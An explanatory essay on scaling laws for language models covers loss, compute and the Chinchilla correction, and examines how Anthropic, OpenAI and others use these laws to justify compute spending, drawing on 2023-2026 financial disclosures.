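# Scaling laws in AI investment: what they predict about new models and what they do not

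## What a scaling law measures

A scaling law is a formula that relates how well a language model predicts text to the size of the model, the amount of text it trains on, and the computation used in training. Researchers find the formula by training many small models and fitting a curve to the results. They then extend the curve to models larger than any they have built. "Law" here loosely means a regularity that has held over a very wide range. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) made the idea well known. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) revised the advice on how to divide computation between a bigger model and more text.

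Developers want such curves because, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, they usually get only one attempt at a very large model. They cannot find the best settings by trial and error at full size, so they rely on a curve fitted to smaller runs. AI companies also use the curves to argue for buying more chips. That argument assumes that more computation lowers prediction error, that lower prediction error makes a more capable model, and that a more capable model makes a better product that brings in more revenue. A scaling law is evidence only for the first of these claims. Many disputes over whether "scaling has stopped" confuse the three.

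### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while a rare one splits into several. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and their collection of about 16 billion words came to about 23 billion tokens, or roughly 1.4 per word.

Pre-training, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token. The model starts with random internal settings. The training program feeds it text, and at each position the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program then adjusts the settings so that the token that really came next would have been a little more probable. It repeats this over a very large body of text. The text itself supplies the correct answers, so no human has to mark the predictions. *Compression and Intelligence*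 (Greene, 2026) describes the hope that the regularities a model absorbs from one sequence will help it predict others.

The loss measures the model's error at each step. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61, so confident mistakes produce a high loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do the same for every other word and average the negative logarithms. That average is the pre-training loss, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

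Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 to two successive correct tokens. The losses are 0.69 and 1.39, and their mean is 1.04. Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the mean loss, or 2.83 here. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 and a perplexity of 50,257, while a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

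The same figures measure compression. With logarithms to base 2, the two tokens in the example take one bit and two bits, so three bits is the least space in which anyone could store them and later recover them using the same model. A better predictor therefore makes a smaller file. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, draws on this equivalence to argue that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a huge amount of data. That may be right, but a loss figure cannot establish it. Only separate tests can show whether a better compressor is also better at writing software.

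Loss figures from different models are also hard to compare directly. Suppose a second model treats the two tokens of the example as one and gives that token a probability of 0.125. Its predictions are exactly as good, because 0.5 times 0.25 is 0.125, yet its loss per token is 2.08 instead of 1.04, and its perplexity is 8. The choice of text matters just as much, since some kinds are easier to predict than others. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, lists such differences among the obvious obstacles to comparing model families.

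The model should also be tested on text it did not train on, because otherwise a good score may show only that it memorised the answers. Kaplan and colleagues held out 660 million tokens for testing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes how OpenAI, when it published the losses of its commercial models in November 2026, measured them all on one fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase.

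### Parameters, training tokens and FLOP

The internal settings that training adjusts are the model's parameters, and their number, N, is the usual measure of a model's size. The number of tokens that the model processes during pre-training is D. The third quantity is compute, C, the total number of arithmetic operations that the training takes. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For the standard kind of model a simple approximation connects the three:

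compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The figure of six operations per parameter for each token comes from a count by Kaplan and colleagues. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four. The count leaves out smaller items, such as the table that turns tokens into numbers.

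Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Their stated compute budget was 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, so the approximation is accurate to within a few per cent. A chip that sustained a thousand trillion operations a second would need almost 19 years to do this, which is why developers spread a training run over thousands of chips. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on any given token, N should count only the parameters used on each token.

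A developer can double a model's parameters and halve its training tokens, which keeps compute the same but changes the loss. The compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens is the one that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Predictions from a scaling law with compute as its only input assume that the developer splits compute well.

### The general form and its diminishing returns

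The usual form of the law is:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which no model can go below. A is a positive constant that sets how much avoidable error remains at a given compute, and the exponent α sets how fast that error shrinks as compute grows. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found that this form fitted models of images, video and computer-generated mathematics problems, with different constants for each. *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (2025) applies it to image compression.

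Loss has a floor because text is not fully predictable. After the words "my sister's name is", no amount of training reveals which name a stranger will write. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) treats this leftover uncertainty as a property of the data alone. The loss above the floor, called reducible loss, measures the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones.

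Researchers cannot observe the floor directly, so they estimate it as another constant in the fit. For language, the estimate is unreliable. Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful figure for natural language even with data from the largest models of 2020. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their laws without a floor, while Hoffmann and colleagues included one. Curves with and without a floor can look almost identical over the range of the small runs, but they diverge at larger scales, where the expensive run will be.

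The arithmetic is easiest to follow with invented numbers. The table below is an illustration and describes no real model. It assumes a floor of 1.0, a starting run whose reducible loss is also 1.0, and an α of 0.1. (The compute exponents that Henighan and colleagues fitted for images, video and mathematics lay between 0.10 and 0.19.)

| Compute, as a multiple of the starting run | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall in loss from the last tenfold increase |
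|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | n/a |
| 10 | 0.79 | 1.79 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 1.63 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.10 |

Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, a cut of about 21%. Each further tenfold increase cuts the remaining reducible loss by the same percentage, so the absolute reduction gets smaller each time. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.1) = 2^10, or about 1,000, times the compute.

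According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. At that pace, a thousandfold increase in compute takes a little over four years, and a single training run becomes more than two hundred times as expensive. The compute needed to reduce loss also depends heavily on the exponent α. With an α of 0.2, halving the reducible loss would take 32 times the compute; with an α of 0.05, about a million times.

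Diminishing returns are therefore part of the law and don't show that it has failed. In the table, the run with 100 times the starting compute lowers the loss by 0.16, after the previous step lowered it by 0.21. An investor who hoped for another 0.21 may be disappointed, but the curve predicted exactly this loss of 1.63. If the run had ended at 1.75, the result would have been worse than forecast, and the developer would need to explain why. The data might be poor, the balance between model size and training text might be wrong, something might have broken at a scale nobody had tried before, or the curve itself might have stopped holding. Outsiders who lack the forecast tend to compare a new model's improvement with the previous one or with the publicity, so a run can look like a failure to them even when it matched the forecast.

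A small fall in loss may also matter more than its size suggests. Henighan and colleagues took models trained to generate images and retrained them to classify pictures. Classification kept improving smoothly with model size even after the loss on generating images had flattened out near its floor. They concluded that the last small reductions in loss can carry a lot of meaningful information. Their evidence came from images, but it is a reason to test large language models' abilities directly instead of inferring them from the drop in loss.

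Better methods also shift the curve. If a new training method needs half the compute to reach the same loss, every run counts as though it had twice the compute, and A in the formula becomes smaller. Lu (2026) argues in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* that the compute in the classical law is best read as an abstract quantity of work on the model, so how hard a given improvement is to achieve in practice depends on efficiency as well as on the exponent. A curve fitted with last year's methods can therefore be too pessimistic about this year's run.

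Explanations of why error shrinks as a power of compute are still theoretical. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) proposes that text contains an enormous number of learnable patterns, a few very common and most rare, and that training picks up the common ones first. Each further increase in compute then reaches rarer patterns and removes less error. Suppose the frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which a pattern's importance falls as a power of its rank. The total importance of the patterns still to learn then also falls as a power of the number already learned, which matches the shape of the error curve.

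### From pre-training to release

Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a piece of text but is a poor assistant. It may well respond to a question with more questions, because the text could plausibly continue that way. To make the model useful to people, developers post-train it. They first fine-tune it on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Before release, developers also test the model for safety, connect it to tools such as a web browser, and decide its price and how much computation it may use to reason before answering.

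The scaling law described here covers only pre-training. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pre-training loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, which teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. He still considers loss a valuable research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Raschka makes a similar division, in which pre-training gives a model its knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it put the knowledge to use. Mowshowitz is more critical, estimating that a measure confined to pre-training misses at least half the picture.

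A finished model's results depend on all of these stages. When OpenAI announced *GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026, for example, it credited pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together. A company can therefore release a much better product built on a base model whose loss has hardly fallen. It can also pre-train a model with a much lower loss and see little benefit until it improves the later stages.

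Judging a finished model requires a different measure. A common one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and picks the values that best reproduce the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, with no maximum. It warns that developers can inflate their models' scores by tuning them to particular benchmarks. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, which its documentation for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) describes as a fork separate from the public leaderboard. The AECI adds Anthropic's private benchmarks, so its scores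 are not on the same scale as ECI scores.

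## Anthropic's case for spending, from 2023 to its share offering

Some of the people who fitted the first scaling laws for language models later raised money on the strength of them to train larger models. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) had ten authors, and four of them (Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei) co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in 2021. Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, became Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public, so outsiders can follow its spending from year to year.

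### The pitch to investors in 2023

In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a slide deck that Anthropic had been showing to investors. The company hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. It expected to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model with the working name Claude-Next, which it said would be ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day. It estimated that training would take about 10^25 FLOP, roughly thirty times what OpenAI had used for GPT-3 in 2020.

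A scaling law can take a number like 10^25 as its input, but it predicts a model's loss and has no unit for capability, so it cannot express "ten times more capable." Anthropic also told investors in the deck that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would "be too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards.

The second of those claims has held up poorly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026, partly because users disliked several of its recent models. Anthropic had been among the leaders a few months earlier, so a leading developer could evidently still lose ground.

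Investors funded Anthropic anyway, in growing amounts. The company announced rounds of $450 million in May 2023, $13 billion at a $183 billion valuation in September 2025, and $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation in February 2026. It raised a further $65 billion at a valuation of just under $1 trillion, The Decoder reported in *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC*.

### Amodei on the price of a model

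In June 2024 Amodei told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that current models cost about $100 million to train and that runs costing about $1 billion were under way. He expected runs costing $10 billion or $100 billion in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027.

Anthropic's spending fell short of that schedule. The news site The Information reported late in 2025 that the company expected to spend about $9.7 billion that year, including $4.1 billion on training, according to figures compiled by Epoch AI. That total, which includes salaries, is less than the lower of Amodei's two figures for a single model.

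Amodei's reasoning is clearest in his January 2025 essay on the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He described scaling laws as the finding that larger training runs give smoothly better results across a range of cognitive tasks. In his hypothetical example, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. He also argued that cheaper training makes companies spend more, because smarter systems are so valuable that companies put every saving into a better model. Amodei used "scaling law" for a relation between money and useful skill, whereas the 2020 paper measured a relation between compute and prediction error. His version may well be true, but it needs separate evidence.

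In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained to John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, why a developer can lose more money every year and still have a sound business. Suppose it trains a $100 million model in 2023, and that model brings in $200 million in 2024. During 2024 the developer also trains a $1 billion model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, and in 2025 it spends $10 billion on the next model. It loses $100 million in the first year, $800 million in the second and $8 billion in the third. Yet each released model earned twice what it cost, and the annual losses come entirely from paying for a larger model before it has earned anything.

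This example assumes that ten times the spending brings in ten times the revenue. If that assumption fails at the final step and the $10 billion model earns only $4 billion, the $6 billion loss is several times larger than all the earlier profits combined.

Amodei seems well aware of this. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a company that bought a trillion dollars of compute, expecting a trillion dollars in revenue, could go bankrupt if it took in only $800 billion. Tae Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* quotes him conceding in the same interview that Anthropic was "spending somewhat less than some of the other players". A few months earlier he had complained of rivals who were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. Kim thinks this caution was a mistake, and that Anthropic underestimated how fast demand would grow.

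By May 2026 Amodei was telling developers that Anthropic's growth had greatly increased its need for computing power, according to a New York Times report quoted by Michael Parekh in *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*. In April the company had committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Amazon put $5 billion into Anthropic, with an option on up to $20 billion more, as Axios reported in *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Anthropic then agreed to rent a whole data centre from its competitor xAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the price at up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic's entire compute bill for 2025.

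### The 2026 prospectus

When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, by Mowshowitz's reading. It had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of compute, which is about six times its cash and nearly twelve years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. The commitments run over many years, so the company doesn't need the money now, but it does need revenue to keep growing very quickly.

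Compute spending has grown about as fast as the pitch implied. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is about ninety times the 2023 rate when annualized. The article gives OpenAI's growth as threefold a year, compared with Anthropic's fourfold.

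Revenue grew even faster for most of this period. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

In the third quarter the order reversed, and compute grew faster than revenue. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, gives the figures from an amended version of the filing:

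| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 48% | 58% |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | just over $2 | $1.72 |

Anthropic bought about half of the third quarter's compute, $5 billion worth, under short-term commitments. It told investors that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multiyear contracts, and that it plans to replace it with long-term capacity. Dina notes that TechCrunch judged the dip more likely to be temporary than lasting. That seems fair, since a company short of chips pays more for a while. The extra cost also supports Kim's criticism, because at least part of it seems to come from having ordered too little earlier.

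The analyst Jason Bloomberg is more pessimistic in *The hidden threat in Anthropic's prospectus* (2026), a guest column for SiliconANGLE. He complains that Anthropic's 88 risk factors, which fill 93 pages, leave out diseconomies of scale, where the average cost of each unit rises as a company grows. Software firms can sell another copy at almost no extra cost, and cloud companies' unit costs fell as they expanded, even though they had to buy servers. Bloomberg doubts that AI will follow either pattern. One quarter of expensive short-term rentals is thin evidence for such a general claim. Training does have a diseconomy of scale, though, because under a scaling law each further cut in loss takes more compute than the one before. Whether that harms the business depends on what customers will pay for the improvement.

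In its prospectus, Anthropic addresses the question of slowing gains by telling investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to do the research that produces the next AI. Mowshowitz takes this, which he calls "closing the loop", to be the core of the business plan. The 2023 pitch was about one much larger training run, while the newer plan relies on developing better methods faster, and a curve fitted with today's methods cannot forecast those.

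The filing also came weeks after Amodei called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. As Mowshowitz reads the document, Anthropic will let in outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Investors therefore have to consider a possible slowdown that the company itself wants and that would reduce the value of $800 billion of compute.

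### Where the compute goes

Developers use compute mainly to train the models they release, to run a much larger number of experiments beforehand, and to serve customers. Anthropic's prospectus separates serving customers from the other two. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers.

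Running Anthropic's existing products takes less than a third of the $8.9 billion compute bill, or under $3 billion, and revenue in the second quarter alone was $11.6 billion. The products therefore earn several times what they cost to run. If the company stopped developing models, it would be very profitable until its competitors overtook it. Most of the compute bill is a bet on models that don't exist yet, and the scaling argument is needed to justify that part.

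A pre-training scaling law forecasts the result of one large run, so it can justify only part of a lab's research spending. Where outsiders have been able to estimate the split, most of the money goes to other things. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models accounted for only a minority of it. The rest went to experiments and unreleased models. Anthropic may divide its research compute differently, but most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, which suggests that final runs are a modest part of its spending too.

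Experiments lower the whole curve by improving data, training methods and reinforcement learning. No published formula predicts how much a given number of experiments will lower it. A developer may still be right to spend more on experiments than on final runs, but it would be relying on its record of finding improvements.

Anthropic has published one finer breakdown, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute during one week in July 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. One week is a small sample. The company published the figure because it considers compute among the easiest inputs to AI research for an outsider to verify. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*,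 quotes it as saying that compute could therefore be "a critical lever" in any future agreement to slow down.

### The three links

The case for spending, whether made in a pitch deck, an interview or a prospectus, rests on three claims: more compute lowers a model's loss, lower loss makes the model more capable, and a more capable model brings in more revenue. The scaling law supports only the first claim, and only if the developer can find enough good data and the curve continues past the largest training run so far.

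The second link has plenty of evidence, but it comes from testing finished models. This link is also less regular than the first, since a small fall in loss may bring a large gain on one test and none on another.

The third link depends on factors that have little to do with the model. A developer can improve its model and still lose sales if a rival improves faster. Prices and the cost of running the model also matter. Anthropic's accounts are about the best evidence that the link can hold, since revenue outgrew compute spending for more than two years. They don't show how much of that growth came from scale, because the company also improved its post-training and built a popular coding product over the same period. Higher revenue also pays for more compute, so causation runs both ways.

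A chain of reasoning like this is less certain than any one of its links. Someone who is 90% confident in each of the three links, and treats them as independent, should be only about 73% confident in the whole.

People who sell compute tend to treat the links as one. Kari Briski of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, writes in *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI* that the pre-training law lets developers expect "predictable improvements in model intelligence and accuracy". Briski gives no argument for this step from the first link to the second. Briski then adds a law for post-training and another for "test-time scaling", in which a model does more computation before it answers. Hard questions can take more than 100 times the compute of a single quick answer, and Briski expects this to increase demand for Nvidia's products. Both effects are real, but calling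 them laws suggests that they are as well established as the loss curve, and Briski gives no fitted formula for either.

### Altman's "Three Observations"

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the same case more briefly in a February 2025 essay called "Three Observations". He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that the value to society of a linear rise in intelligence is "super-exponential". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

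The claim about logarithms is a loose version of the first two links, and it predicts slightly larger gains than a scaling law does. Under a logarithm, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, whereas under the power law of the previous section, each tenfold increase removes less loss than the one before. The two nearly agree over short ranges, because C^(−α) is close to 1 − α ln C when α ln C is small. With an α of 0.1, ten times the compute lowers a reducible loss of 1.0 by 0.21, while the logarithmic approximation gives 0.23. At a thousand times the compute, the reductions are 0.50 and 0.69. Loss is not intelligence, and Altman may have had benchmark scores in mind, but the logarithm is at best a good description over a limited range.

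Taken alone, the logarithmic relationship between intelligence and resources is an argument against spending. If intelligence rises by one step each time resources rise tenfold, each step requires ten times the resources of the last. The investment pays off only if the value of each step also rises enough, so the case for spending depends on Altman's claim about value.

To show how fast value must grow, the table below takes Amodei's starting point, a $100 million model that earns $200 million, and compares three assumptions about what each further step is worth. The figures are illustrative and in billions of dollars.

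| Training cost | Revenue if each step adds $0.2 billion | Revenue if each step triples it | Revenue if each step multiplies it by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 20 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 200 |

In the second column, revenue rises in a straight line with intelligence, and the developer loses money from the second model onwards. In the third, revenue grows exponentially, tripling with every step, but the developer still loses money from the second model onwards because costs rise tenfold. The last column, which Amodei used in his example, is the only one in which every model pays for itself.

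If revenue is proportional to R^b, where R is the money spent on training, then the return on each dollar is proportional to R^(b−1). It falls with scale when b is below 1 and rises when b is above 1. Value that grows exponentially with intelligence therefore does not keep the return from falling unless b is at least 1, which is presumably why Altman wrote "super-exponential". If the factor by which revenue grows with each tenfold increase in spending keeps rising without limit, it must eventually pass ten, whatever it was at the start, and the return on each dollar then rises.

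"Eventually" is a problem for anyone with debts to repay, and Altman gave neither a date by which value would overtake cost nor measurements to support the claim. The falling prices he observed make the timing tighter. If the price of a given level of ability drops tenfold in a year, a model has perhaps a year or two to earn back its cost before it becomes a cheap commodity. Anthropic's revenue from 2023 to mid-2026 fits a b of at least 1 reasonably well, but that is one company in a few very good years, when it was also taking customers from others.

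### The whole industry's commitments

Other companies have made the same bet on a larger scale. By late October 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, and some of it is unrelated to AI. Epoch AI's forecast is a better guide to spending in a single year. Epoch expected the industry's capital expenditure on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output and about 3% of US GDP.

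Epoch AI doubts that this growth can last in its present form. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can expand for a while by taking a larger share. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's supply triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that, quadrupling each year would require the industry to more than double its capital spending annually, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Even without that, it doesn't expect progress to stall, because flat spending would still add chips and the chips keep improving.

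For now, lenders are willing to finance Anthropic's computing. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's suppliers have arranged about $35 billion of debt to buy chips designed by Google, and a further $15.2 billion of loans to build data centres. Much of this debt depends on guarantees from companies that profit from the sale. Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google, supports much of the first loan in case Anthropic stops paying. Google does the same for the data centres in case their operator, Fluidstack, fails to pay its rent. Broadcom has since agreed to absorb losses on a $63 billion lease if Anthropic defaults. Dina reports that, in that deal, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will fund a new company that buys Broadcom's chips and leases them to Anthropic from 2027.

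These guarantees make the loans safer for lenders, and Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on growth. But if a model disappoints, a chip supplier could lose orders and also have to cover the loans it guaranteed. The Bank of England also saw a risk of losses spreading. According to Reuters, its Financial Stability Report of late November 2026 described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was more likely to spread to others. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank also thought that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures, despite recent falls, and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

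## Sizing a training run: GPT-3, Chinchilla and Llama 3

Before a large run starts, a developer usually knows how many chips it has and how long it can use them. This fixes its training compute, but it still has to choose the model's size. Compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, so a larger model has to be trained on less text. From 2020 to 2022, many developers used a scaling law that gave the wrong balance between model size and training text, and they built models several times too large for their compute.

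### The 2020 recipe

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers, the standard design for language models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They fitted a separate power law for each thing that could hold a model back:

- loss ∝ N^(−0.076) when the model's size is the limit
- loss ∝ D^(−0.095) when the amount of text is the limit
- loss ∝ C^(−0.050) when compute is the limit and the developer splits it well

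Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by about 5%, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%.

The compute law assumes that compute is split well between model size and training steps. (A step is one adjustment of the parameters, which the training program makes after each batch of text.) To find that split, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" treats the loss as the sum of two terms. One falls with the model's size, with an exponent of 0.077, and the other falls with the number of steps, with an exponent of 0.76. Doubling the size cuts the size term by 5%, while doubling the steps cuts the training term by 41%. A modest amount of training nearly removes the training term, and most of the remaining error comes from the model being too small.

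Kaplan and colleagues found that the model size giving the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, C, grew as C^0.73, while the amount of text grew as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. They also advised stopping training when the loss was about 10% above the level it would eventually reach, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". In 2017, Hestness and colleagues had found the opposite, that text should grow faster than the model. Kaplan and colleagues noted the disagreement but did not resolve it.

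"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" noted that its recipe must eventually fail, because the training text grows so slowly that the compute law ends up predicting a lower loss than the data law allows for that amount of text. The paper estimated that this would happen at about a trillion parameters and 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. Later in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 came within a factor of three of that compute.

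GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it used about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The 2020 coefficients would have given a larger model, with about 300 billion parameters trained on 150 billion tokens, including the doubling of compute that the paper assumes for practical batch sizes. OpenAI thus increased model size more cautiously than the fit implied. Other developers then copied GPT-3's amount of text and used most of their extra compute to train larger models. The table uses model sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues listed in 2022. Its last column previews their correction, a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

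| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND, FLOP) | What the 20-token rule gives for that compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 34 billion parameters, 0.7 trillion tokens |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.15 × 10^23 | 51 billion parameters, 1.0 trillion tokens |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 65 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |
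| MT-NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 85 billion parameters, 1.7 trillion tokens |

### Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then used three methods to estimate the best split of compute between model size and training data.

**Training curves.** The Chinchilla team trained models of several sizes for four different lengths each, the longest 16 times the shortest. After smoothing the loss curves, they found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. In the power law they fitted to those runs, model size and the amount of training text both grow as C^0.50, where C is compute.

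"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", the Chinchilla paper, tested nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At each budget, models of many sizes were trained, with fewer tokens for the larger ones so that every run used the same compute. Final loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because very small models lack capacity and very large ones were trained on too little text. The researchers fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget to estimate the best size, then fitted a power law across budgets. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the amount of training text as compute to the power 0.51.

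**One formula.** They fitted all the final losses at once with an equation:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the error from having only N parameters, and the third is the error from training on only D tokens. Replacing D with C/(6N) gives the loss for a fixed amount of compute C as a function of N. This loss is lowest where α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β, so the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β were equal, model size and text would each grow as the square root of compute. The fit gave growth exponents of 0.46 for size and 0.54 for text. Text needs the larger share of new compute because loss falls a little more slowly with text than with size.

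All three estimates imply that the number of training tokens should roughly double whenever the number of parameters doubles, which keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters nearly constant. The training-curve method gives a ratio of about 20, or 20.2 billion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and 21.2 trillion for one with a trillion.

The rule sets D, the number of training tokens, at 20 times N, the number of parameters, so training compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². Setting this equal to GPT-3's 3.15 × 10^23 operations gives an N of about 51 billion and a D of about 1 trillion. With the same compute, OpenAI could have trained a model less than a third of GPT-3's size on more than three times as much text.

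Hoffmann and colleagues tested the idea with Gopher's compute budget, for which their three methods gave a best model size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They trained Chinchilla at the top of that range, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%, and Chinchilla did better in 51 of the subjects. On 62 varied tasks from BIG-bench, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also beat MT-NLG on three of the four common-sense tests with results for both models, although MT-NLG was trained with almost 50% more compute.

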